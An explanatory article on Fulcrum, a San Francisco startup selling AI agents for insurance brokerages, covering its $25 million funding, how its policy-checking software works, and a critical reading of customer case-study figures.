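# Fulcrum's $25 million funding round and its AI agents for insurance brokerages

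## The January 2026 announcement and the work it concerns

Fulcrum is a San Francisco company that sells AI software to insurance brokerages in the United States. A brokerage finds, arranges and services insurance for its clients but does not carry the risk itself. On 27 January 2026, Fulcrum announced $25 million in funding. The venture capital firm CRV led the round, and South Park Commons, Foundation Capital and angel investors (individuals investing their own money) took part. Arjun Mangla, the chief executive, told Axios about the funding the same day.

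The company calls its products AI agents. An AI agent is software in which a language model uses other programs to carry out a task of several steps. Fulcrum says its agents analyze coverage and claims, write proposals, prepare sales material for clients and carriers, check policies and issue certificates. It also reports large time savings, based on its own statements and those of its customers.

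### Two rounds under one number

Startups usually sell shares to investors in rounds. The seed round comes first, often before the product has paying users, and pays for building it. The Series A comes next and is normally larger, and by then investors want to see customers and revenue. In each round, a lead investor negotiates the terms and commonly invests the most.

Fulcrum's $25 million is the total of two rounds raised about two years apart. Tonelli (2025), in *Fulcrum Unveils Policy Checking AI to Transform Insurance Workflows*, a post on the company's blog, dated the seed round to late 2023 and named South Park Commons and Foundation Capital as its leads. Foundation Capital also says in *Building the context graph for insurance* that it led the seed round, and that CRV led the Series A. The press release's phrase "led by CRV" therefore applies only to the second round. Fulcrum received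 part of the $25 million in 2023 and has probably spent much of that part, so treating the whole sum as new money for 2026 would overstate what the company has to work with.

Fulcrum's $25 million covers two rounds, and it is hard to say how much came from each. The split is clearer for FurtherAI, another startup that sells AI for insurance work. Sacra's *FurtherAI* lists a $5 million seed round in April 2025 and a separate $25 million Series A that October.

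One source, YesPress' online profile *Arjun Mangla*, puts the Series A at $18.75 million, which would leave $6.25 million for the seed, but it cites nothing for its numbers. The split is plausible, and the figure is oddly precise for a guess. However, according to the profile, nearly a third of the 50 largest US brokerages were customers in 2024, but Tonelli counted only ten of them in September 2025. The split is therefore only a lead to follow up.

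A regulatory filing would be better evidence. Companies that sell shares privately under Regulation D, the exemption startups commonly use, file a Form D with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) within 15 days of the first sale, according to Innolope's *Limbik Inc*, a data page about an unrelated startup. The form gives the size of the offering and how much the company has raised so far. Web searches for a Form D from Fulcrum return only results for other companies. They also return no valuation (the price investors put on the whole business), which a Form D would not include anyway. A search of the SEC's database, EDGAR, for Fulcrum Tech Incorporated, the legal name in Fulcrum's *Terms of Service*, would show whether the company has filed one.

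### One policy, from quote to renewal

Suppose a building contractor needs liability insurance, which pays when the contractor's work injures someone or damages their property. The contractor goes to a brokerage, where a salesperson, called a producer, wins the account and an account manager then services it.

The brokerage sends a description of the business to several carriers, the insurance companies that issue policies and pay claims. It also sends the loss runs, which are earlier carriers' records of the contractor's past claims. Carriers that want the business send back quotes, each in its own format, with a price, limits, deductibles and a list of exclusions. The account manager uses these to build a proposal, the document that presents the quotes and the recommended coverage to the client. The contractor picks a quote, and the brokerage asks the carrier to bind it, which puts the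 coverage into force. A short temporary document called a binder then stands in for the policy until the carrier issues it, sometimes weeks later.

When that policy arrives, somebody has to compare it with what the carrier quoted and the client agreed to, a task called policy checking. The check covers the name of the insured business, the addresses, the limits and deductibles, and the endorsements, which are amendments that add, remove or change cover. If something is wrong, the brokerage asks the carrier to correct it. Errors can also enter in binders and proposals, and Fulcrum says the check at Higginbotham, a customer with 140 offices, includes those documents too.

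The brokerage's work continues after the contractor has a correct policy. A property owner wants proof of insurance before letting the crew on site, so the brokerage issues a certificate of insurance, a short document that shows a third party what insurance a client holds. A busy contractor can need many of these. If the contractor buys another truck or takes on a new kind of job, the policy needs an endorsement. *Meet Insurance Brokerage*, a training page for Salesforce's own software, includes renewals, cancellations and endorsements in this servicing stage, along with copying changes from the carrier's systems into the brokerage's. When the policy nears its expiry date, the account manager asks for new loss runs, and the round of quotes begins again.

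The brokerage keeps its client and policy records in a database called an agency-management system. Fulcrum names one such system, Applied Epic, in its press release. Carriers have their own systems, and many of the documents go between brokerage and carrier as email attachments. By the end of the year, the contractor's liability limit may appear in the quote, the proposal, the binder, the policy, the database record and a stack of certificates. The account manager has to make sure the limit is the same in all of them.

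In most of the tasks on Fulcrum's list, a person copies information from one of these documents to another or compares two of them. Big “I”'s *Fulcrum Joins ACT*, a notice from the trade association for independent insurance agents, also lists loss run processing. Fulcrum says one system should handle the whole process. In Insurance Journal (2026), the company argued in April that AI which only summarizes documents or drafts proposals brings limited benefits while the rest of the process stays disconnected. This is also an argument for buying more of Fulcrum's products, but the contractor's policy shows why it has some force, because a perfect proposal is of little use if someone retypes the limit wrongly a week later.

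### Why brokerages sent the checking away

Heffernan Insurance Brokers, a Fulcrum customer and one of the 25 largest US brokerages, processes tens of thousands of policies a year. Before it adopted Fulcrum's software for policy checks, its staff did most of them by hand and the firm needed outside capacity to finish them, according to Fulcrum's case study. Such capacity comes from business process outsourcing (BPO) firms, often offshore, which do clerical work for brokerages.

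Policy checking was among the first tasks to be outsourced. It suits outsourcing because there is a lot of it, it is repetitive, and the person doing it never has to meet the client. Outsourcing it also required a cheap way to move documents. Jamie Cuffe told Fortune (2026) that the internet provided this in the 1990s and 2000s, when workers could for the first time do the job anywhere and send it back. Cuffe, who runs Pace, another startup that sells AI for outsourced insurance work, expects AI to take over the same tasks now.

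The complaints about outsourcing concern time and lost context. A policy goes from the carrier to the brokerage, out to the checking firm and back, perhaps more than once. In Insurance Journal (2026), Fulcrum argued in May that people have to verify details again at each handoff, and that the account manager, who knows the account best, often sees the work only after the fact. Its case study adds high costs and uneven quality, which it puts down to inconsistent training and poor links between systems. A check at Heffernan could drag on for up to 15 days. (In the January press release, 15 days became the *minimum* for delivering a policy. Those are different baselines, and any claimed improvement looks bigger against the second.)

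Everyone making these complaints sells the replacement or has bought it, and no outsourcing firm gives its side. Fulcrum itself says brokerages paid for the service for decades, so it must have been cheap enough or good enough for most of them. The complaints may still be accurate, since they describe problems one would expect when someone on another continent who doesn't know the client checks a contract.

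Missing a discrepancy can cost far more than checking for one. Suppose the contractor's quote and proposal listed a $2 million limit, but the policy was issued with a $1 million limit and nobody noticed. A court then orders the contractor to pay $1.6 million to an injured passerby. The carrier will generally pay only the $1 million in its policy, leaving the contractor $600,000 short. The natural target for a lawsuit is the brokerage, which should have caught the mistake. If the mistake were a wrongly added exclusion, the shortfall could be the entire claim.

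Brokerages call this risk errors and omissions (E&O) exposure, meaning they could be sued over a professional mistake, such as missing coverage. Fulcrum notes in the Heffernan study that even small discrepancies between quote and policy can create it. The company gives no dollar figure, and a typical one would be hard to estimate because the cost depends on the size of the unpaid claim. Presumably most discrepancies never affect a claim, so careless checking, whoever does it, is hard for a brokerage to spot until a claim goes unpaid.

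### From two founders to about forty staff

Mangla and Sambhav Anand, the chief technology officer, both studied computer science at Columbia University, where Mangla was Anand's teaching assistant in a data structures course, according to Fulcrum's *About Us*. Mangla became a management consultant at McKinsey. Anand worked on special projects at the lender Affirm and built an on-demand gas startup in Manhattan that has since closed. Insurance may not have been the first idea. South Park Commons' *Fulcrum*, the investor's page about the company, still includes an old biography that describes Mangla as working at McKinsey and looking into what happens after a customer buys hardware.

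They founded Fulcrum in 2023. Foundation Capital says the company had no customers when it first met the pair, though Jaya Gupta of Foundation had already worked with Mangla at McKinsey. After the seed round, the firm introduced the founders to prospective customers, including one that is now among Fulcrum's largest, and helped them find their first head of sales. By Foundation's account, they arrived at their first industry conference with half-finished workflows, and brokers signed contracts within days of meeting them. As an investor, Foundation has an interest in telling the story this way, but its account shows that some of Fulcrum's early customers came through the company's backers.

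Some of Fulcrum's customers are also backers. Tonelli lists two brokerages, M3 and Holmes Murphy, among the participants in the seed round, through a partnership with BrokerTech Ventures. M3 is also on Foundation's list of Fulcrum's customers. BrokerTech Ventures is a brokerage-run accelerator, a program that gives young companies a small amount of money and many introductions. Its co-chief executive, Dan Keough, is chairman and chief executive of Holmes Murphy. Praise from a customer that is also a backer carries some weight because the brokerage uses the product, but the brokerage also stands to gain if Fulcrum does well.

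The dates here are hard to reconcile. BrokerTech Ventures picked Fulcrum for its 2025 group of nine startups, which began in Des Moines, Iowa, that April. Fulcrum was not among the ten chosen for 2024. Yet Tonelli places M3 and Holmes Murphy's investment in a round that closed in late 2023. Either the two brokerages invested more than a year before the accelerator took Fulcrum on, or the blog post treats two separate investments as one.

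The accelerator gave each startup in the 2025 group $50,000, or 0.2% of the $25 million Fulcrum raised. Fulcrum surely gained more from meeting all of the accelerator's owners and partners, because those firms buy this kind of software.

Tonelli had written about the seed round four months before the January announcement, and BrokerTech Ventures had disclosed its $50,000 investment even earlier. These disclosures undercut the claim in FinTech Global's *InsurTech firm Fulcrum raises $25m to scale broker automation* that the $25 million is the company's first publicly disclosed outside funding, since only the total seems to have been new in January.

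By then Fulcrum had two main products on the market. It had started with proposals and announced policy checking in September 2025. *Fulcrum lands $25 million as AI-driven insurtechs dominate venture capital race* (Araullo, 2026) reported that the company would spend the new money on expanding the platform and on growth among large commercial and specialty brokerages (specialty insurance covers unusual or hard-to-place risks). Coverager's *Fulcrum Raises $25M to Tackle the Messy Middle of Brokerage Operations* reported the same plan, and FinTech Global also mentioned deeper links with agency-management systems. The founders' post, *Why insurance?*, refers more vaguely to going "deeper into the systems that power insurance". None of these accounts gives a budget, hiring target or date against which to measure the company's progress.

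Later in 2026 Fulcrum bought Megaphone, a marketing platform for cryptocurrency projects that had grown to more than five million users and had run campaigns for Coinbase and Forbes. Fulcrum did not disclose the price. Megaphone's founders joined Fulcrum, Albert Hu as founding product manager and Catherine Chang as founding product designer. The purchase looks like a way of hiring them, because the announcement focuses on the two founders and why Fulcrum wanted them, and doesn't mention the future of Megaphone's software. Their titles suggest that Fulcrum had sold to some of the country's largest brokerages without a dedicated product and design team.

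It had about 40 employees at that point, up roughly 150% in a year, according to Coverager's *Fulcrum acquires Megaphone*. That implies about 16 employees a year earlier. Insurtech Insights' *Fulcrum strengthens AI offering with Megaphone acquisition* has the same figures, probably from the same source.

A news search through December 2026 found no later funding round. The trade coverage doesn't mention a sale of Fulcrum either, though that is weak evidence that there wasn't one. Coverager's company profile, *Fulcrum Inc*, lists the business as active, with $25 million raised from four investors in four rounds. The four investors could be CRV, South Park Commons, Foundation Capital and BrokerTech Ventures. The four rounds are harder to explain, because the seed round, the Series A and the accelerator's money make only three. Coverager shows the dates and amounts only to paying clients.

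## How the agents work, as Fulcrum and its customers describe them

Almost everything public about how Fulcrum's software works comes from Fulcrum, its investors and its customers, and most of it is marketing. Fulcrum's job adverts and terms of service, written for engineers and lawyers, are often more specific than the press release. The best-documented task is policy checking.

### A policy check from start to finish

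Fulcrum leaves the brokerage's database, its agency-management system (AMS), in place. Fulcrum's *Why Brokerages Are Adding Workflow Layers Without Replacing Their AMS* (2026) presents the AMS as the place to store finished work. Staff do the work in Fulcrum's product, a layer on top of the AMS, and then send the result back.

The check begins with collecting the documents. In its January press release, Fulcrum said the software takes policies directly from email. At Heffernan, it fetches them from Applied Epic, according to Heffernan Insurance Brokers' *How Heffernan Transformed the Policy Checking Status Quo* (2025). Staff can also supply the files. Lauren Sebastiani, an account manager and team lead at Heffernan, said in a Fulcrum-sponsored Insurance Journal article that she uploads the new policy and last year's.

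The email connection may be more limited than it sounds. The Outlook add-in that Fulcrum lists on Microsoft's marketplace can access only the message the user has open and its attachments. To collect every policy as it arrives, Fulcrum would need a different connection, which it hasn't described.

Next, the software turns the policy into data by finding and labeling each term in a document that can run to hundreds of pages. Fulcrum's counts of these terms vary. Its *How Sihle Insurance Group Cut Policy Delivery Time by 30+ Days* describes checks of hundreds of fields at Sihle, a Florida brokerage. The Microsoft listing mentions more than 1,000 data points. Mangla, the chief executive, told the newsletter next play that there were thousands, in *Meet the quietly impressive startup transforming the top 100 insurance brokers*, a profile that Fulcrum supported. These counts may all be true, since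 a policy for 200 buildings contains 200 addresses, but they don't measure how thorough a check is.

The software then compares the extracted terms with another document, and the mistakes it catches depend on which document is used. Heffernan worries mainly about differences between the quote and the issued policy. Sebastiani uploads two successive policies, and at Higginbotham the software compares new documents with the records on file. Sebastiani once found an address change that had gone uncorrected for a whole policy year after the outsourced check missed it. If the carrier had printed the same old address on the renewal, comparing the two policies would not have revealed the error.

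The agents produce a list of discrepancies. Higginbotham's checking team finds a line-by-line list ready when it logs in. At Sihle, the list also includes missing coverage, and Fulcrum adapted the checks for flood and wind insurance. At Heffernan, the leaders of specialty practices set coverage standards that apply to every review in their specialty.

Someone then goes through the list. If the policy is right and the brokerage's record is out of date, the account manager updates Epic, but if the policy is wrong, the carrier has to change it. When someone copies a mistaken limit from the policy into Epic, the two records agree, and a later comparison between them won't reveal the mistake.

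Both situations are common. Fulcrum reports in its Higginbotham case study that 23% of checked policies needed changes from the carrier, and that the brokerage pushed 188,391 updates into its own database in 60 days. Fulcrum gives a rate of 367 policies a day for Higginbotham, which works out to roughly 9 updates per policy if that rate held every day of the week, or 12 if only on working days. Many of these updates are probably routine, because a renewal changes dates and premiums even when nobody has made a mistake.

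When a carrier makes a mistake, Sebastiani flags it and the software drafts a correction request to the underwriter, the carrier employee responsible for the terms. According to Heffernan's own article, the software can also send the request. The brokerage then delivers the finished policy to the client, which Sebastiani can do from the same window, with a note and a payment link.

### What Fulcrum has disclosed about the design

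In the one sentence of its press release about the underlying design, Fulcrum says the product combines several large language models, "purpose-built for the insurance lifecycle", with the company's own retrieval, reasoning and validation stages. The release doesn't name the models or give an error rate.

Fulcrum's *Applied AI Platform Lead* (2025), a job advert from September 2025, gives much more detail. It lists the tools in use as closed- and open-source models, retrieval, document-parsing libraries and Braintrust, a product for monitoring what language models produce. The new hire's duties include extracting data in several passes, tracking where each value came from, and testing the system automatically, so Fulcrum may not have finished or even started that work at the time.

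The stages themselves are standard techniques, and what they do in general is well understood.

In retrieval, the software splits a policy into passages, picks those most likely to contain, say, the deductible, and gives only those to the model. This makes a 300-page document manageable, but the search can miss a relevant passage. Suppose the first pages show a $5,000 deductible and an endorsement on page 212 raises it to $25,000. If the search returns only the first pages, the model will report $5,000, and its answer won't show that the endorsement was missed.

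"Reasoning" is a looser term that usually means the model generates intermediate steps before its answer. This helps when the answer depends on several passages, such as a limit and an endorsement that reduces it for certain kinds of work. The advert also mentions tool calling, in which the model runs other programs, for example to look up a record.

Validation means checking the result. Ordinary code can confirm that a policy's expiry date falls after its start date, or that a quoted sentence appears on the cited page. A second model can grade the first one's answer. The "self-eval pipelines" requested in the advert are probably something similar. Grading catches some mistakes, but a second model given the same incomplete passages may well approve the same wrong answer.

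Tracking where each value came from matters most to the person reviewing the output, who can go straight to the right page. Fulcrum's product page *Servicing workflows* says every step is "traceable to the source".

"Purpose-built" probably doesn't mean that Fulcrum trained its own large models from scratch. The advert describes a team of fewer than ten people, which would more plausibly adapt models that other companies built. One way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on examples of the task. Another Fulcrum job advert, *Applied AI Engineer*, lists fine-tuning among the duties. Yet on its home page, *Build the brokerage of the future*, Fulcrum promises never to use customers' data to train models. Its terms of service do let it use anonymized or aggregated data to develop its products. Fulcrum might get its training examples from that data, or it may do little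 fine-tuning in practice.

Fulcrum has probably also measured its error rate but not published it. In the first advert, it asks for automated regression tests, which rerun the system on a fixed set of documents after each change to see whether anything has broken. If the correct answers for those documents are known, the tests can also measure accuracy with little extra work.

next play wrote that a useful product required an AI that "would not hallucinate" (make things up), and that Fulcrum appeared to have built one. Fulcrum's lawyers were more careful. Under the terms, customers accept that the output may be incomplete or inaccurate.

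Fulcrum's executives don't attribute the company's advantage to the AI models. Lexie Tonelli, the head of strategy and operations, says in Fulcrum's sponsored article *How AI Built for Insurance Is Helping Brokerages Work Smarter* (2026) that the main weakness of general-purpose AI tools is that their outputs don't suit insurance work. A general tool might summarize a policy well but leave the account manager to type the results into Epic.

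Foundation Capital says each task leaves a "decision trace", a record of what happened and why, and that these traces add up to a "context graph" of how brokerages work. This could start with something as simple as storing the reason an account manager dismissed a flag. Foundation describes the graph as something Fulcrum is still building.

### Four differences in an invented policy

The following example is invented. Dunmore Roofing accepts a quote for liability insurance, and the policy that arrives differs from it in four places.

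| Term | Quote | Issued policy | What a field-by-field comparison finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit | $1 million per occurrence | $500,000 per occurrence | The difference, at once |
| Deductible | $5,000 per occurrence | $5,000 per claim | Nothing, unless "per occurrence" has its own field |
| Named insured | Dunmore Roofing LLC | Dunmore Roofing Inc. | Different text, but not whether it matters |
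| Exclusions | Asbestos, pollution | Asbestos, pollution, and an endorsement limiting cover to "scheduled operations" | At most, an extra form |

The limit is the easy one. Both documents contain a number with the same label, and simple software can tell that the numbers differ.

The deductible looks identical if the software stores only the amount. But if scaffolding fell and injured four people, that would be one occurrence and four claims, so Dunmore would pay $5,000 under the quote and up to $20,000 under the policy. A system with a separate field for the basis of the deductible would catch this difference, which is one reason the number of fields matters.

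A text comparison flags the change of name just as it would flag a missing comma, but this difference could be serious because an LLC and a corporation are different legal entities. If Dunmore's owner converted the business last spring, the policy is right and the brokerage's record needs updating. If not, the carrier has insured the wrong company. The account manager may have to call the client, because neither document shows which is true.

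The endorsement is the hardest. Its title doesn't contain the word "exclusion", and the schedule at the back lists only residential roofs, so the policy no longer covers Dunmore's warehouse work, which is a third of its business. If the quote listed every form by number, the software could at least report that the policy has an extra one. But a person or program would still have to interpret the wording and connect it with the kind of work Dunmore does to see what the form does.

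Language models have an advantage over older software here. Anand, the chief technology officer, said in the press release that even the best software built on hand-written rules couldn't handle the variation in brokerage documents. A language model can interpret a clause nobody wrote a rule for, provided it gets the clause and a description of the client's business. In its Microsoft listing, Fulcrum advertises that it can detect subtle wording changes in policies of more than 300 pages. The job also includes judging which changes matter, because many make no difference to the client but one may leave the warehouses uninsured.

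### Proposals, certificates and comparisons

The other tasks use much the same extraction step but put the results into a different document. For a proposal, the software takes the terms from the carriers' quotes and places them in the brokerage's template. Sebastiani's proposals now take terms directly from the quote instead of through Epic, where fields can carry over last year's data. At M3, Fulcrum and the brokerage first redesigned the proposal, including its descriptions of coverage. If the proposal misstates the quote and the later policy check uses the proposal as its baseline, the check will flag a correct policy as wrong.

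Certificates are shorter and more repetitive. The software combines policy data with the requester's details, and staff resolve any items it flags. The contract behind the request can be harder to deal with. For example, a property owner may demand a higher limit than the contractor has, which a certificate can't change. *Proposal generation*, another Fulcrum product page, describes a separate tool that searches clients' contracts for insurance requirements.

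Coverage comparison sets quotes or policies side by side, and a related tool checks for gaps against the client's requirements or the brokerage's own standards. Account managers also use the software to answer clients' questions. Sebastiani attaches the policy, adds the questions and gets a draft reply to refine. An unnamed account manager told Douglas, in *Reclaiming broker time*, an article produced in partnership with Fulcrum, that the software's simple breakdowns made policy forms easier to understand and explain to the client. This is useful, especially for new staff, but it also means that some people reviewing the software's answers are learning the subject from them.

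### Claims work at a firm that doesn't decide claims

Fulcrum's press release mentions "claim analysis", but the carrier, not the software, decides claims. A brokerage helps its client before and after that decision, and Fulcrum's home page lists three workflows for this work: "Loss Runs Analysis", "Claims Reporting Requirements" and "Challenge Claims Denial".

Each carrier formats its loss runs differently. Fulcrum's software puts them into a common format and summarizes them, which helps most at renewal, when carriers use the client's claims history to set a price. A claim that appears twice, or one still listed as open years after it closed, can make a client seem riskier than it is. Catching these errors mostly means comparing dates and amounts.

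Reporting requirements are the policy's conditions on when and how the client must tell the carrier about a claim. If the client misses a deadline, the carrier may be able to refuse payment. The workflow presumably finds these conditions in the client's policies and lists them.

Fulcrum gives little more than a name for the third workflow. The agent most likely reads the carrier's denial letter and the policy, looks for wording that supports the client, and drafts a reply. This is closer to legal argument than to checking. Software like this will draft a challenge whether or not the carrier was right, so someone at the brokerage has to judge whether it is worth sending. In the 2026 sponsored article, Tonelli also mentioned brokerages using the tools to analyze a claim scenario, which could mean working out whether a policy would cover a loss before the client reports it.

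The terms of service may limit some of this work. Customers need Fulcrum's written approval before submitting health information and other sensitive data, and loss runs for workplace injuries often describe the injuries.

### Who approves the changes

Fulcrum says in its press release that the software identifies discrepancies and updates client records "without manual intervention". The company makes an equally broad claim in its Heffernan case study, describing an agent that will "fully automate policy checking from start to finish" while account managers concentrate on clients and renewals.

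Sebastiani, who works at the same brokerage, reviews the checklist and pushes the updates to Epic. She calls being able to do the review herself "huge", because the account manager knows the account best.

Other customers' accounts are closer to hers. Higginbotham's checking team inspects the flagged items before pushing updates. At Sihle, assistants start most of the checks and fix simple problems, and account managers handle the difficult ones. A vice president at the Utah brokerage Buckner told Fulcrum that account managers can click a button, walk away and come back to a finished check, but they still push the updates themselves. Heffernan's own article says the final policy goes to the client "once validated", but doesn't say who or what validates it.

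The simplest way to reconcile these accounts is that the software works alone between the click and the list, and a person approves what happens next. "Without manual intervention" would then be an exaggeration for the customers who have described their process in detail, though it might be accurate for others. Under the terms of service, customers approve "workflow automation" before launch and take responsibility for "automated actions" they have approved, so Fulcrum evidently expects some brokerages to let the software act by itself. The 2026 sponsored article makes the more modest claim that tasks such as policy checking don't need manual intervention "for every transaction".

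Tonelli told Douglas that a group of testers at the brokerage usually spends two to four weeks on policy checking, proposals or certificates before everyone else gets access. Before the first real check, the brokerage must also approve the field mappings, which determine where each extracted value goes in its database. A bad mapping could put a correct value in the wrong field for every policy.

Tonelli says users still have to start each task once the system is running, though this may vary by customer, since Fulcrum calls the checks at Heffernan and Higginbotham "always-on". Where users do have to start each task, a policy that nobody submits isn't checked. Buckner is working on comparing expiring policies with the checks its staff have run, to find the policies they missed.

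An account manager who reviews only the software's list of discrepancies can easily catch false alarms by checking them against the policy, but won't see any discrepancy the software missed. If it missed Dunmore's endorsement, the account manager would have to go through the policy to find it, which is the work the product is supposed to remove. Fulcrum's terms make the customer responsible for reviewing the output, and the company doesn't promise that the software will find every error or omission.

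The volume of work also makes careful review harder. Higginbotham has more than 3,000 updates a day, and Sihle's chief technology officer says its account managers "just review the output at this point". Staff who find the list right day after day have less and less reason to open the policy, though neither the volume nor the quote shows that anyone is careless.

Whether this is worse than before depends on how thoroughly a brokerage used to check its policies. Tonelli doubts that account managers at firms that didn't outsource policy checking were really doing it, and M3 had more than 400 policies waiting for a check when it started using the software. A quick review of an imperfect list is a clear improvement for a policy that nobody would have opened, but staff who used to compare every page could miss errors they would have caught if they now look only at the list.

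## What customers report

Several brokerages say Fulcrum's software has cut weeks from their policy checks and hours from their proposals. Most of these statements appear in Fulcrum's case studies and on its home page, where the company chooses which customers and numbers to include. Fulcrum also sponsored the Insurance Journal article about Lauren Sebastiani, the Heffernan account manager, as well as Douglas's article and the next play profile. Heffernan published one account on its own website. Many of the speakers give their names and job titles, so they probably mean what they say. But none of them compares their results with those of similar teams working without the software, or says how many errors the software missed.

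### Heffernan's changing numbers

Heffernan started using Fulcrum for proposals in 2024 and then moved on to policy checking. Fulcrum published a case study in August 2025 and has since revised it at least twice. The versions are inconsistent with each other and with Heffernan's own account.

| Version | Share of checks | New time | Old time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fulcrum, August 2025 | 80%, "tens of thousands annually" | 15 minutes on average; elsewhere 5–10 minutes | Two weeks; elsewhere 15 days |
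| Fulcrum, late September 2025 | 80%, "thousands yearly" | 15 minutes on average | Two weeks; elsewhere up to 15 days |
| Heffernan Insurance Brokers, September 2025 | "now transitioning 80%" | 15 minutes for standard policies | Up to "multiple days" |
| Fulcrum, January 2026, for customers in general | Not given | Same day | At least 15 days |
| Fulcrum, November 2026 | Not given | 15 minutes | About 15 days |

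In August 2025 Fulcrum wrote that its agent handled 80% of Heffernan's policy checks. Seven weeks later, Heffernan was still moving checks to the agent. By November 2026 Fulcrum had dropped the 80% figure and put "100% adoption" at the top of the page. The only 100% figure explained in the text is adoption of the proposal tool, which Heffernan had reached before it started on policy checks, so the share of checks the agent now handles is unknown.

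The change from "tens of thousands" to "thousands" may only reflect rounding. If Heffernan processes 12,000 policies a year, for example, 80% of them is 9,600, which a marketing department could describe either way.

The new times could also be consistent with each other. If the software runs for 5 to 10 minutes and a person then spends a few minutes on the results, the total is about 15 minutes. Fulcrum calls the 15 minutes a "turnaround time" without saying when it starts or ends, and Heffernan doesn't define a standard policy. "Same day" refers to delivering the policy to the client, which includes more steps.

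The figure for the old process is a bigger problem. Fulcrum compares an average of 15 minutes for the new process with "up to" 15 days for the old one, which sounds like the slow end of the range. Sebastiani remembers it taking two weeks, sometimes longer. Her employer's description of "multiple days" could mean four. The new process is clearly much faster, but nobody can work out how much faster without an average for the old one.

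Kelly Planeta, then Heffernan's operations manager, shares the byline of the August 2025 case study with Fulcrum's Lexie Tonelli. Planeta says the brokerage has "caught so many things" it would otherwise have missed. This is the most relevant statement in the case study, but it includes no figures, and the claimed threefold return on investment has no dollar amounts. Heffernan attributes the return to lower spending on outside capacity and to internal efficiency.

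In the latest version of the Fulcrum case study, Planeta, by then chief operating officer, said a whole division of account managers now issues certificates in one to two minutes each, down from five to eight. This figure is more useful because it compares times before and after for one defined task, but it lacks the number of certificates and an explanation of who timed them.

The proposal figures vary too. Sebastiani says an outside vendor used to return proposals in 24 hours, and she now builds one in about 10 minutes. Leticia Trevino, formerly Heffernan's chief operating officer and now head of its sister company Mavrix, describes an eight-hour process involving three or four people and says the resulting proposal "looked like a ransom note". In the press release, Fulcrum says proposals used to take six to eight hours and now take under two. Sebastiani's 24 hours is time spent waiting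 for a vendor, while the eight hours seem to be mostly work, so the two figures can't be used as the same baseline.

### Two weeks of waiting, one hour of work

In an invented example, an account manager named Marta sends a policy to an outside checking firm, where it sits in a queue for 14 days. A checker then spends 40 minutes on it and returns a list of discrepancies. Marta spends 20 minutes reviewing the list and correcting the brokerage's records. The check takes two weeks, though it involves only an hour of work.

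With AI software, Marta spends 2 minutes uploading the policy. The software runs for 10 minutes while she does something else, and she then spends 15 minutes reviewing the results and updating the records. Turnaround has fallen 99.9%, from 14 days to 27 minutes. Total working time has fallen from 60 minutes to 17, but 40 of the 43 minutes saved were the checking firm's, so Marta saves 3 minutes.

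Marta's employer may still be delighted, because it no longer pays the checking firm and the client gets the policy two weeks sooner. The brokerage also finds errors sooner, so it can correct a wrong limit before a client has an accident. But these benefits don't give Marta time for more clients.

Sebastiani's own gain is probably larger than Marta's. After the 14-day wait, she used to spend another hour entering updates in Epic by hand, and she says the updates now take seconds. She still has to review the discrepancies but doesn't say how long that takes.

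Crest Insurance Group, an Arizona brokerage with 19 offices, shows the same gap between speed and output. According to Fulcrum, Crest's turnaround fell from 30 days to under 30 minutes, making it at least 1,440 times as fast, while the number of policies it checks each month rose by 70%. Both figures can be true because a brokerage can only check the policies it receives, and policies presumably spent most of the 30 days waiting in a queue. The change in turnaround therefore doesn't measure the change in output.

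Fulcrum also says that in the first 90 days Crest completed 2,700 policy checks and had 2,700 conversations with the AI assistant. The totals could be identical, but one may be a copying mistake. Fulcrum describes the old offshore reviews as "thorough", even though it sells a replacement for outsourcing. Crest's complaint was that the reviews often came back weeks after the renewal deadline.

Crest introduced the software in phases, starting with a pilot group, so it could have compared that group's errors and hours with those of teams still waiting for access. Fulcrum hasn't published such a comparison, which would be much stronger evidence than a before-and-after figure.

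### M3, Sihle and Higginbotham

Fulcrum says its software processed more than 400 unchecked policies in its first week at M3, a Wisconsin brokerage. In the headline on the same page, Fulcrum makes the stronger claim that the backlog was "cleared". Processing 400 policies is easy for software that needs a few minutes for each, but clearing them also requires someone to review the discrepancies and ask carriers for corrections. At 10 minutes per policy, that would take staff about 67 hours. Fulcrum doesn't say how many errors the policies contained or how long they had gone unchecked.

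Amber Seitz, M3's manager of digital products, says proposals for new clients used to take a full business day, including overtime, and now take about an hour. The page doesn't include the number of proposals or any information on how complex they were. Elsewhere on the page, Fulcrum gives the saving as "1-10+" hours per proposal, a range wide enough to fit almost any result. In an earlier version, Fulcrum gave much the same account without naming a speaker and promised "measurable revenue growth", but provided no measurement of it.

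M3 is also one of Fulcrum's backers through BrokerTech Ventures, which M3's chief executive, Mike Victorson, co-founded.

Sihle, the Florida brokerage, reports that policies now reach clients more than 30 days sooner. Kelsey Bethel, its director of commercial lines, ran the rollout, and Fulcrum says the tool was in full use within two weeks. Before that, a few employees checked every commercial policy that about 50 account managers and assistants produced. Now those 50 run the checks themselves. Spreading the work over more people would have shortened the queue even without AI, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the software. The third headline result is "higher confidence" in policy quality, but staff could be more confident because the policies are better or because the software's list looks complete.

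Fulcrum's Higginbotham case study has the most numbers. The number of policies checked per day rose from 33 to 367, an elevenfold increase that Fulcrum calls "10x faster". Fulcrum also claims a fifteenfold increase in capacity and doesn't explain the difference. Higginbotham used to split the checking between a dedicated team and client-facing staff across the firm. If the 33 covers only the dedicated team, the real increase is smaller.

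Fulcrum says Higginbotham's team can now cover its "entire book of business". Bettie Baggette, an executive vice president, says that book has 225,000 policies. At 367 a day, the team would check only about 134,000 a year if it worked every day, or about 92,000 if it worked only on weekdays. The rate may still be rising, or some policies may not need an annual check.

Carriers had to change 23% of Higginbotham's policies, the only published figure for what any customer's checks found. This suggests that the checks are worth doing, but it is a poor measure of how well the software does them because it leaves out errors that nobody found and false alarms that staff had to dismiss. There is also no figure for the old manual checks. If they also sent back 23% of policies, the software found errors at the same rate but in many more policies. If they sent back 30%, the software may be missing some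 errors.

### Returns on the licence

On Fulcrum's home page, Mike Manis, who leads Lockton's West region, reports a "blended 5:1 ROI" on the cost of the licence, with the top users closer to 15:1. If a licence cost $2,000 a year and an hour of an account manager's time cost $50, a 5:1 return would be worth $10,000, or 200 hours a year, about four hours a week. Manis gives neither price, so both are invented here, and the result depends heavily on them.

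The return also varies widely among users. If a fifth of them get 15:1, the rest average only 2.5:1. The calculation compares the benefit with the licence cost alone, so it leaves out the cost of training and probably of managing the rollout. Saved hours turn into money only if the brokerage spends less on overtime or outsourcing, or gives its staff more accounts.

Katie Tragakis, a senior account manager in the same region, says on the same page that work an outside firm used to return after two weeks is now "automatic and immediate". She is also describing waiting time, so her account doesn't help explain the 5:1 figure.

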